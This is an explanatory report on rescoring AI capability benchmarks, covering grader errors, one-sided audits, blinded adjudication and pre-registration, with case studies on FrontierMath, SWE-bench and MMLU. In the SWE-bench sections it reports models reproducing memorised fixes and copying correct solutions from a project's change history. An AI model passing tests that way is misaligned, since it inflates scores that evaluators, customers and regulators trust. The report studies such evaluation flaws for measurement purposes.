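# Blinded Adjudication and Pre-Registered Rescoring of AI Capability Claims

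## What does it mean to rescore an AI evaluation?

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. Someone gives the model a set of tasks, a program or a person judges each output, and the share of accepted outputs becomes the model's score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that many people reuse to compare models. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers, journalists and regulators rely on them. But benchmarks contain mistakes. The official answer to a question may be wrong, the question may have two sensible readings, or the grading program may reject a right answer because of its formatting. People who find such a mistake usually fix it and recompute the score. This is rescoring, a change to the questions, official answers, graders or exclusions that alters a score after the model has produced its outputs.

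The people who rescore an evaluation generally know the original score, and some care a good deal about it. Medical researchers have long faced a similar problem, and this report covers two of their remedies. In blinded adjudication, reviewers decide disputed cases without knowing whose result is at stake. In pre-registration, researchers record their rules before they see the results. Following a single question through an AI evaluation is the easiest way to see where either remedy might fit.

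### From a question to a public claim

Suppose a benchmark of 500 questions in shop arithmetic includes this invented item (the usual word for one question or task): "Pens cost £1.20 each and every third pen is free. How much do seven pens cost?" The customer pays for five pens, so the answer is £6.

The person who writes the item also writes its reference answer, 6.00, which the benchmark treats as correct. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, call this person the annotator and reserve "evaluator" for whoever judges the outputs later, though much of the literature uses "annotator" for both. The distinction is worth keeping because an evaluator who can see the outputs can shift the reference answer towards a particular model's answers, which an annotator who works before any model has answered cannot do.

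The question reaches the model through a harness, the software that sets the model's prompts, tools, memory and limits. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, separates the harness that runs and grades the test from the one that lets a model use tools and act over many steps. Here the word covers both. Choices at this stage can change a score before anyone grades an answer. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* compares four software libraries that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. No two used the same prompt, and the default setting for randomness ranged from 0 to 1. These differences mattered little on such a simple test. One open model scored between 74% and 80% across different settings, a spread that chance could explain. On SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real software, switching the harness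 alone changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Anthropic also measured a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, between the hardware setups with the least and the most computing resources.

The model answers, "Two of the seven pens are free, so the total is £6." A grader (a program, another AI model or a person) compares this with the reference answer and accepts or rejects it. If the grader accepts 420 of the 500 outputs, the score is 84%, and the developer announces that its model "scores 84% on shop arithmetic". This announcement is a capability claim, a public statement that a named model reaches a given level on a given test.

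A capability claim usually includes little about how the score was produced. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a system that traces a statement such as "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" back to the benchmark, subset and metric behind it. They applied it to about 102,000 published results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the publishers had left out at least one setting needed to repeat the run, and 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs each had results from only one party. A reader who sees 84% in March and 87% in June often cannot tell whether the model improved or someone changed the answer key.

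### Scores from several attempts

A model may solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next, so evaluators often run each item several times. Two summaries are common. Mean@k is the average accuracy over k attempts. Pass@k is the share of items that the model solves at least once in k attempts. With four items and four attempts at each, they can come out far apart:

| Item | Accepted attempts | Counts towards mean@4 | Counts towards pass@4 |
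|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 1 |
| B | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 1 |
| C | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| D | 0 of 4 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Score | 7 of 16 | 43.75% | 75% |

Evaluators who have made n attempts at an item can also estimate pass@k for a smaller k. The usual formula, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces to Chen and colleagues' paper on the Codex model, is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over the items. Here c is the number of successes and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random all fail. For item B and k = 2, one of the six possible pairs consists of two failures, so the item counts 5/6. Over the four items, pass@2 is 58.3%. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. At k = 1 it gives the plain average, as *N-GRPO* (2026) notes.

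How much a single correction changes the score depends on the summary metric. If a reviewer finds that the grader wrongly rejected one attempt at item D, mean@4 rises from 43.75% to 50%, and pass@4 rises from 75% to 100%. If instead one of the four accepted attempts at item A turns out to be wrong, mean@4 drops by the same 6.25 points, but pass@4 does not change. Pass@k also counts lucky successes, and *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a very large k gives flawed reasoning more chances to stumble on a correct solution.

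### Six kinds of change

Corrections differ in what they change and, most importantly, in whether the old outputs can still be used. The examples below are invented and all concern the question about pens.

| Change | Example | Can evaluators reuse the old outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a reference answer | The key has £7.20 because its author missed the second free pen; the maintainers change it to £6.00. | Yes |
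| Repairing a question | The text leaves open whether sales tax comes on top; the maintainers add "tax included". | No |
| Excluding an item | The question refers to a price list that the file lacks; the maintainers drop it. | Yes, over fewer items |
| Fixing a grader | The program expects the text "6.00" and rejects "£6"; the maintainers make it compare numbers. | Yes |
| Changing the harness | A length limit cut off the model's working; the evaluators raise the limit. | No |
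| Voiding a run | The model found the answer key online; the evaluators strike out its answer. | Yes |

The last column follows a distinction from *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026), an audit of nine benchmarks on which models apply written rules, such as tax law, to individual cases. If the model's input and the question at issue stay the same, evaluators can score the same outputs with the old and new methods, and the whole difference is due to the correction. If the wording changes, the model has to answer again, and the difference in scores also reflects ordinary variation between runs. Some repairs replace the task itself. For example, one airline question in the audit did not specify how to allocate baggage. Adding the condition that the cost be minimal resolves the ambiguity but makes it a different question.

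Changing the harness produces new outputs, so it is strictly a rerun, not a rescoring. The table includes it because the new score usually appears under the same model and benchmark names, and because evaluators tend to make several kinds of change at once. Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic addressed faulty grading and unclear tasks and also switched to a less restrictive harness. Those two scores alone do not show how much each change contributed.

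Exclusions need particular care because they can raise a score without anyone re-marking an answer. If the maintainers of the shop benchmark drop 20 items that the model failed, its 420 successes become 87.5% of 480 instead of 84% of 500. Xiao and Cai therefore require anyone who excludes items to report both the original and the remaining total. They also found an unannounced exclusion in the official scorer for ConditionalQA, a test of answering questions from policy documents. The scorer leaves a question out of the average when a model's prediction is missing, so a wrong answer lowers a model's score more than a missing one. Voided answers also raise the question of what to divide by. *Scientific Agents* (2026) subtracts answers voided under its lookup rule from the correct ones and keeps all 60 problems in the total, which is stricter than removing the voided problems from the total.

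Reviewers cannot correct some faults. In the test set of PolicyGuardBench, where models judge whether a sequence of actions broke a policy, Xiao and Cai found 60 groups of identical inputs with conflicting reference answers. A model that answers consistently must get some of these wrong, but a reviewer can't tell from the inputs which answers to change. Correcting a label in one benchmark also doesn't correct copies of it in others. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that benchmark builders copy labels from older benchmarks, "errors and all".

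### How a grade can be wrong

A grader's verdict is one thing and the correctness of the output another. *Grading the Grader* (2026), a study of an automated data-analysis system, records the two separately and relies on human inspection for the second. Crossing them gives four cases:

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
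| **Output is wrong** | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

Rejecting "£6" because the key has "6.00" is a false rejection. If the maintainers fix this by accepting any output that contains the number 6, they will also accept "The customer pays for 6 pens, which makes £7.20", which is a false acceptance. Both errors occur in published benchmarks. One grader that Xiao and Cai examined deleted decimal points, so it turned a correct tax bill of 259,487.13 into 25,948,713 and rejected it. Another gave full marks to messages that stated the cost of some equipment correctly but left out or reversed the required judgement on whether the budget would cover it.

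Grading errors can affect some of the models being compared more than others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a scorer that treated the last option mentioned in a response as the model's answer. It penalised models that gave an answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, but did not affect terse models. On one test, this gave a fine-tuned model (one with additional training) a spurious lead of 29.8 points. The researchers believed the result and wrote it up before withdrawing it.

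### Adjudication, blinding and pre-registration

In adjudication, designated reviewers apply written criteria to decide whether an output or event counts. In an AI evaluation, they typically decide whether each output with a doubtful grade answers the question.

Blinding means withholding from a reviewer any information that could sway the ruling, such as which model produced the output. For *TalkTag* (2026), a system that marks grammatical errors in transcribed speech, the reviewer judged competing annotations and learned only afterward which came from the model and which from the reference. The three engineers who checked 58 grading verdicts for *Benchmark Factory* (2026) were not blinded. They saw the grader's reasoning while they judged its verdicts, which may have inclined them to agree with it.

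Pre-registration means making a dated, unalterable record of the measure, the analysis and the decision rules before anyone sees the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, counts this as best practice. It extends the practice to approving draft reports before the testers set up the model. To govern rescoring as well, the record would have to state which outputs reviewers will check and what justifies changing a score.

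### Why correct fixes can bias a score

Leaving known errors in place is hard to defend. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a study of how well models identify the intended meaning of a word, points out that when the leading systems score within a point of each other, a few percent of wrong labels can decide their order. The natural place to look for errors is among the failures. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to read the records of failed runs in particular. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents an Arabic-centred model, audited its benchmarks by collecting every item that at least one strong model had got wrong. For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of physics research, reviewers read reports on failed attempts and found that 9 of 168 attempts had failed unfairly. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure*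 (2026) applied its second, more lenient check only to answers already marked wrong, and scores went up.

Rereading only the rejected outputs is an efficient way to find errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled*, Guo (2026) examined the images in a standard recognition test that all 66 of a group of classifiers got wrong, and found that 61% were mislabeled, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. But it is a risky way to correct a score. In the example of 500 shop arithmetic questions, suppose that 15 of the 420 accepted outputs are wrong and 15 of the 80 rejected ones are right. The errors cancel, so the score of 84% is correct. A team that rereads only the 80 rejections will correct the 15 false rejections but miss the 15 false acceptances, and will report 87%, which is three points too high.

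This bias can arise even when every ruling is honest and correct. Timing can also bias the new score, if the team starts checking because the original score was disappointing and stops once the model has taken the lead. An outsider who inspects the 15 corrections will agree with every one. To find the bias, they would have to check the 420 accepted outputs, which nobody has reread.

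## How much have corrections changed published scores?

In the invented shop benchmark, rereading only the failures moved the score by three points. Real corrections have moved scores by about one point to more than thirty. For two widely quoted coding benchmarks, the company that exposed the errors published no corrected scores. This section covers FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems; SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, where models repair or extend real software; and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

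### FrontierMath

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, with funding from OpenAI. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, and a typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported that none of six leading models could solve more than 2% of the problems. The set later grew to 350 problems, with 300 in Tiers 1–3 and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and a script compares it with the reference answer.

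The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing one. When the reference answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit, and a model that makes a mistake will almost never give the same wrong answer unless it repeats the problem author's error. Nearly all errors of this kind therefore cause false rejections, and correcting them should raise scores.

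Epoch AI had expert mathematicians review every FrontierMath problem from the start, and second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 in 20. A later Epoch AI article, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, put the error rate in the original release at 7% and predicted that it would fall as staff found and fixed errors. But in May 2026, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A human review followed, and the changelog on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page, dated 12 June 2026, lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, for a total of 147 out of 350 (42%). The rates were similar in Tiers 1–3 (128 of 300) and Tier 4 (19 of 50).

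So the early estimates were six to eight times too low. The subsample was random, so selective checking can't explain the 1-in-20 figure. The second reviewers probably overlooked most of the errors. Checking a problem that takes days to solve is slow, and a reviewer who follows the author's solution line by line can easily miss the same mistakes the author missed. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's account of the revision, credits AI assistance with exposing the higher rate.

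The low estimate also affected other conclusions. The article that gave the 7% figure suggested that the models of the time could together solve at most about 70% of FrontierMath, even with repeated attempts. If 42% of the problems were faulty, much of the remaining 30% may have been out of reach because of errors in the problems rather than the difficulty of the mathematics.

Epoch AI had repaired individual problems before the large revision. The changelog on its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page describes faults in two Tier 4 problems, fixed in January 2026. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch AI re-marked the stored answers and credited five OpenAI models or settings. The other was in the problem statement, so models had to answer again, and Epoch AI re-ran only those that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at its "high" setting solved the repaired version. Tier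 4 scores were then based on 48 private problems, each worth 2.1 points, so the two repairs together raised each of these two entries by about 4.2 points.

The 10% cut-off saved effort, and a model below it would probably have failed the repaired problem anyway, but it meant that only models that had already done well could gain. The score changes are also no larger than those that routine scoring decisions can cause. For example, technical failures at the provider cut off three of Gemini 3 Pro's Tier 4 attempts, even after at least ten retries each. Epoch AI marked all three as wrong, which may have lowered the model's score by up to six points.

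Version 2 changed scores far more. Its announcement, in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), describes scores as "higher across the board" and model rankings as similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, but the announcement gives no earlier score for this new model. Digital Applied lists two before-and-after pairs on Tier 4. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rose from about 35.4% to 72.5%, and Google's AI co-mathematician rose from 48% to 75.6%. The later figures come from LM Council, a secondary leaderboard, and have margins of error of about seven points either way.

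Correcting 12 Tier 4 problems and removing seven more could, at most, roughly double GPT-5.5's score, unless its answers to other problems also changed. Its original score of 35.4% on 48 private problems means it solved 17. Epoch AI kept two Tier 4 problems public in both versions, so the private set shrank to 41. If GPT-5.5 had failed all seven of the removed problems, their removal alone would raise its score to 17 of 41, or 41.5%. If it had also failed all 12 of the corrected problems before and solved them all afterwards, its score would be 29 of 41, or 70.7%.

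The reported 72.5% is right at this ceiling. It equals 29 successes out of 40, which would fit a run in which one problem failed to complete. Digital Applied attributes the rise mostly to the corrected problem set, which may well be right, but the corrections explain all of it only if every repair turned a failure into a success. The online reference site systems-analysis.ru notes that version 2 changed problem statements as well as evaluation procedures, so GPT-5.5 must have answered at least some problems again. Luck or different settings in the new run could easily account for a few of the extra successes.

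Fewer extra successes could explain the increase for Google's system. Its scores correspond to 23 of 48 before the correction and 31 of 41 after, so eight more would be enough. However, the earlier score is a poor baseline because that run wasn't subject to the computing limits applied to other models.

The two systems kept their order, but the gap between them shrank from 12.6 points to 3.1, well inside the margins of error. Digital Applied argues that a faulty benchmark can still rank models if its errors affect them all proportionally. Here the errors seem to have lowered one system's score more than the other's, although the difference in computing limits makes it hard to be sure. Rankings can be "similar" even when the gaps between models are quite different, and a claim that one model is far ahead depends on the size of the gap. As of 17 November 2026, Epoch AI had logged no further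 corrections to version 2.

### SWE-bench Verified

Errors in software benchmarks are harder to classify, because there is no single right answer to compare with. Each SWE-bench task starts from a problem report in one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and must write a change that fixes the problem. The change passes only if it satisfies hidden tests, which the project's programmers wrote to accompany their fix. In 2024 OpenAI hired experts to filter out tasks with unfair tests or vague descriptions. Three of them independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the 500 that OpenAI kept became SWE-bench Verified.

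By early 2026, the best published score on SWE-bench Verified had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault that an engineer reported.

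They judged 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or 82, to be materially flawed:

- In 49 tasks the tests demanded particular implementation details that a correct solution need not have. For one, in the pylint project, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description. A working solution that uses another name fails at once.
- In 26 tasks the tests covered things that nobody had asked for. One task from the sympy mathematics library came from a change that fixed three separate problems. The description covers one of them, and the tests check all three.
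- The other seven had assorted faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that gave o3 trouble, not to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks are all sound, 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are flawed. This is a lower bound, and the true share is probably higher. Reviewing tasks that a model fails tends to uncover tests that are too strict, whereas tests that are too weak are found mostly among the tasks it passes, which OpenAI's engineers did not review. The extra check on reported flaws also guarded only against false alarms, not against flaws the reviewers missed.

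Three experts had been tasked with removing faults of this kind, but their review missed 82. Careful initial checks by humans also missed many faults in FrontierMath.

If no model could pass any of the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 of 500, or 83.6%, not far above the best published score. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, which involves the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the remark that this parameter may have been added around Django 4.1, information that was not in the task.

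OpenAI interprets this as contamination, meaning that a benchmark's questions or solutions, or material that gives them away, were in the model's training data. The `edit_only` case alone is weak evidence of memorised solutions, because Django's release notes are public and a well-read programmer might have known the same thing. To test for recall directly, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the full details of each task and had it prompt three other models over 15 turns. A further model labelled how much task-specific detail came out, and another checked the worst cases for details leaked by GPT-5's prompts. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact official fix for one task from a snippet of its description. Gemini 3 Flash gave parts of a task's description and the fix word for word from only the task's identifier, and Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line fix together with the comment in the code. These are selected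 examples and do not come from the 31 tasks, so it is still an inference that memory explains those particular successes. The inference is reasonable because the main way for a model to pass a hidden test that requires an unguessable name is to have seen the name before.

Memorized answers to flawed tasks complicate any correction. In an invented example, one model solves 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (80.0%), including 31 flawed ones it memorized during training, and another solves 369 (73.8%), all of them sound. Dropping the 82 flawed tasks leaves each model with 369 of 418, or 88.3%, which raises both scores and erases a lead of more than six points. Nobody knows whether real rankings would have changed like this, because OpenAI did not rescore any results. It stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to use SWE-bench Pro.

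### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro sets longer and more realistic tasks, again taken from the history of real projects. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, about five months after recommending the benchmark, OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew its recommendation.

This time an automated filter screened the whole set, using the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks separately. In the first, AI agents ran the tests and explored the code, and a researcher made the final decisions. This group counted 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the set). In the second, five experienced engineers assessed each task and counted 249 (34.1%). The engineers had to form their own view from the task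 description, the tests and the official solution before they could use the filter's analysis. This is a modest form of blinding that reviewers in many other audits have lacked.

The two groups' judgements overlapped in 74% of the cases the agents had categorised. Disagreement on this scale is ordinary. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), pairs of reviewers judged whether a rejected answer was the fault of the benchmark, the grader or the model, and they disagreed on 56 of 196 questions. Neither of OpenAI's groups looked at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so 200 and 249 are again counts of what reviewers found among the suspect tasks, not estimates for the whole benchmark.

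A model can reach the best score of 80.3% even though some 30% of tasks are broken, partly because "broken" covers opposite faults. Overly strict tests and vague or misleading descriptions cause false rejections. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives the example of a task whose description calls for a single space where the hidden test expects two. Weak tests cause false acceptances because they check too little of the requested feature, so a model can pass these broken tasks even with incomplete work.

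In OpenAI's figures, a score of 80.3% means 587 accepted solutions. The agents judged that about 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark) had weak tests, and the engineers about 69 (9.4%). The third row of the table leaves out the weak tests, and the fourth gives the best possible score for a model that passed everything except those tasks.

| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
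| Mainly weak tests | 30 | 69 |
| Other broken tasks | 170 | 180 |
| Highest score if nobody can pass the others | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Accepted solutions above that limit | 26 | 36 |

Weak tests therefore close only part of the gap. Even a model that passed every other task in the benchmark must have passed at least 26 to 36 tasks whose tests or descriptions supposedly work against correct solutions. (The sum treats each task as having one main fault, while the engineers often ticked several.) Some of those tasks may be unfair but not impossible, since a model can sometimes guess from the surrounding code which name or format a hidden test requires. Models may have passed others by copying the solution. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had removed SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June after it found that some models were copying the correct solution from the project's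 stored history of changes.

Repairing SWE-bench Pro's strict tests would thus raise a given score and tightening its weak ones would lower it, and the balance would differ from model to model. OpenAI published neither a corrected benchmark nor corrected scores, so the net effect is unknown. The closest evidence available on rankings comes from Artificial Analysis's index, which replaced SWE-bench Pro with another test, DeepSWE. After the change, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on other tests. Because the index replaced SWE-bench Pro rather than rescoring it, the change can't show how much bad tasks affected Codex's 31, but it does show that a ranking can depend on whether one doubtful benchmark is included.

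The two groups of reviewers differed most over weak tests, where the engineers' share was more than double the agents'. This may be because both the filter and the agents studied failed attempts. A failed attempt that looks right can reveal that a test is too strict, but a weak test lets wrong attempts pass, and the problem goes unnoticed unless someone doubts the pass.

### MMLU and the questions that every model misses

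MMLU is older and easier to check, since each question has a few fixed options. Students collected its material from freely available online sources. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) describes errors ranging from copying mistakes, such as an answer listed as B in the source and C in the benchmark, to questions with missing context. It also introduced MMLU-Redux, a reviewed version. *Jais 3* cites an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors, and evidence that accounting for them can change how models rank in the worst-affected subjects.

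Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tried an easier way to find wrong official answers. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), a news report on their preprint of 1 December 2026, they gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same option, which differed from the official answer. The MMLU-Redux experts had already addressed 34 of these. Yue and Vance judged the official answer wrong in 29 of the other 35 and left six unresolved. Including the earlier 34, the official answer was wrong on 63 questions, and the models' shared choice was right on 61 of them.

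One question was about how buying an entertainment system made in China affects US net exports and output. The official answer was that both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and output stays the same. This is the textbook view, since the purchase raises consumer spending by the same amount that it lowers net exports.

When a dozen models agree on an answer that differs from the official one on MMLU, the official answer is usually wrong. This may not hold for other tests, because models make many of the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined MMStar, a test with 1,500 questions about images, and found 134 on which every readable model answer was the same unofficial option. The paper calls these candidates, not errors. When two of its models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, compared with 26–27%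 for randomly matched questions. Agreement among models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people who have worked independently.

Because of how Yue and Vance chose their questions, all 12 models had lost the same 61 marks on MMLU. Restoring those marks would add 61 of 5,406, or 1.1 points, to every score, so the ranking could not change. Its stability is therefore not evidence that errors in MMLU are harmless.

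MMLU-Redux had already corrected the answers to 85 of the 5,406 questions. On only 34 of these did all 12 models agree on an answer that differed from the original key. On the other 51, at least one model agreed with the wrong answer or the models split among several options. Correcting these 51 would give marks to some models and not others, and would take marks away from any model that had matched the mistake. Checking only the questions where all the models agree against the key therefore misses 60% of the known errors, including every one that could change a ranking.

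*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, partly fills this gap. It also compared 12 models, and used Claude Opus 5.5 to check the official answers to two groups of questions. Claude judged the official answer wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions that every model had missed (61%) and 60 of the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed (13%). Dropping all 125 questions did not change the order of the 12 models. This is better evidence of stability than the MMLU result, because removing questions on which models disagreed could have changed the order. However, it relies on a single AI reviewer, and the check again left out most questions that the leading models all answered "correctly".

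The *Jais 3* audit started with questions that at least one strong model got wrong, and removed a question only when three judges all found a significant fault. It removed 935 of the 15,675 questions (6%) in one dialect test. *Jais 3* acknowledges that the method cannot detect faults in questions that all the selected models got right.

### The cases compared

Rows marked "calculated" in the table are arithmetic from the published counts.

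| Case | Items judged faulty | How reviewers came to check them | Effect on scores | Effect on rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, January 2026 | 2 of 50 | Single faults, repaired as found; new runs only for models above 10% | Up to about 4.2 points (calculated) | Not reported |
| FrontierMath version 2, June 2026 | 147 of 350 (42%) | AI-assisted review, then human review | Higher across the board; GPT-5.5 on Tier 4 from about 35.4% to 72.5% | Similar |
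| SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 | 82 of 500 (16.4%), a lower bound | 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently | No corrected scores | Unknown |
| SWE-bench Pro, July 2026 | 200 or 249 of 731 (27.4% or 34.1%) | 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged | No corrected scores; could go either way | Unknown |
| MMLU, December 2026 | 63 of 5,406 (1.2%) | 69 questions on which 12 models agreed against the official answer | About 1.1 points for every model (calculated) | None possible |
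| Medical benchmarks, November 2026 | 125 of 552 checked (23%) | Questions that all 12 models missed, or on which the top four disagreed | Not compared here | None |

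## Why does checking only the failures distort a score?

Several of these audits started from answers that models got wrong. In the invented shop benchmark, such a check raised a correct score of 84% to 87%. The size of the bias depends on the model's real ability and on how often the grader errs in each direction.

### The arithmetic of a one-sided audit

Let p be the model's true accuracy, b the share of its correct answers that the grader wrongly rejects, and a the share of its wrong answers that the grader wrongly accepts. The accepted outputs are then a mixture of right and wrong ones:

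observed score = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Suppose a reviewer rereads every rejected output and never makes a mistake. This restores all the false rejections, and the score becomes

score after checking the failures = p + (1 − p)a

which is never below p. The excess, (1 − p)a, consists of the false acceptances. If the same reviewer rereads only the accepted outputs, the false acceptances disappear and the false rejections stay:

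score after checking the passes = p(1 − b)

which is never above p.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 items with a true accuracy of 70%, and the grader rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 15% of wrong ones. Of the 700 correct answers, the grader accepts 665 and rejects 35. Of the 300 wrong answers, it accepts 45 and rejects 255.

| What the reviewer checks | Outputs counted as correct | Score | Error in points |
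|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 710 | 71.0% | +1.0 |
| Only the 290 rejections | 745 | 74.5% | +4.5 |
| Only the 710 acceptances | 665 | 66.5% | −3.5 |
| Everything | 700 | 70.0% | 0 |

The raw score was one point too high. After the reviewer correctly reversed 35 false rejections, it was 4.5 points too high, because those rejections had been cancelling most of the false acceptances. The check changed the error from the difference between the two kinds of mistake to the full number of false acceptances. Checking only the failures therefore makes a score less accurate whenever it finds fewer than twice as many false rejections as there are false acceptances. Here the reviewer would have had to find more than 90 false rejections to improve on the raw score. Someone who has read only the rejections doesn't know how many false acceptances there were, and so can't tell whether the correction helped.

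Checking only the failures does little harm when the grader accepts almost no wrong answers. On FrontierMath, for example, a wrong answer will almost never match the key. Xiao and Cai measured the effect of a fault in RuleArena Tax, a test of applying tax rules. The program that produced its reference answers had left out an instruction to enter zero when a subtotal is negative. Xiao and Cai restored the instruction, which changed 27 of the 300 reference answers, and then re-marked every answer from three models, including those already accepted. Sixty-one answers went from rejected to accepted, and only one went the other way. That one had matched the faulty reference because its own errors happened to cancel. For this fault, rechecking only the failures would have given almost the same result. Weak software tests and lenient AI judges are more likely to accept wrong answers, so checking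 only the failures would distort the score more.

The bias also differs between models, since a weaker model has more wrong answers for the grader to accept. With a false-acceptance rate of 15%, a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 91.5% after its failures are checked, and one with a true accuracy of 50% scores 57.5%, so a gap of 40 points shrinks to 34. The ranking stays the same as long as the grader treats both models' mistakes alike and reviewers check both models' failures. If a developer rereads only its own model's failures, the ranking could change. Two models with a true accuracy of 70% might both score 71.0% before the check, and the developer's model would lead by 3.5 points after it.

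### Lenient second looks

Real reviewers make mistakes, and a failures-only audit counts their mistakes in one direction. Of the 290 rejected outputs in the example, 255 deserved it. Suppose the reviewer restores the 35 correct ones and also gives the benefit of the doubt to one in five of the others. That adds 51 wrong answers, and the score rises to 79.6%. If l is the share of rightly rejected answers that the reviewer lets through, the general formula is

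p + (1 − p)a + (1 − p)(1 − a)l

There are ordinary reasons for l to be above zero. The reviewer knows that the grader rejected the answer, looks for a reason the rejection might have been unfair, and often finds one in an odd phrasing or an unstated assumption. Equally odd phrasings among the accepted answers don't lower the score, because nobody rereads those answers.

In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure*, an AI judge reread four open-weight models' answers that the official scorers of several image-question tests had rejected. On ST-VQA, which asks about text in photographs, the judge accepted 28–48% of them, adding 7.5 to 10.8 points to the models' scores. On TextVQA it accepted 21–32%, adding 3.4 to 6.1 points. On part of ChartQA, a test about charts, it accepted at most 4% and the scores barely moved, so it wasn't accepting answers indiscriminately. Many of the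 accepted answers were probably right, but because the judge reread only rejected answers, scores could not go down. The average increase on ST-VQA was 9.2 points, much larger than the 1.4-point gap between the closest pair of models. On each of two tests, one pair of adjacent models swapped places in the ranking.

### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. They measure a diagnostic test's accuracy by comparing it with a better method, the reference standard. Because the reference standard is often expensive or unpleasant, doctors mostly order it for patients whose first test looked abnormal. The true condition of the other patients remains unknown.

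Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describe an invented cancer screening programme. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan. Seventy-five of these agree to a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But at these rates, there would be about 67 cancers among all 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 among all 400 with normal scans. The scan therefore catches roughly 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. Begg and Greenes devised this correction, which weights each group by its full size.

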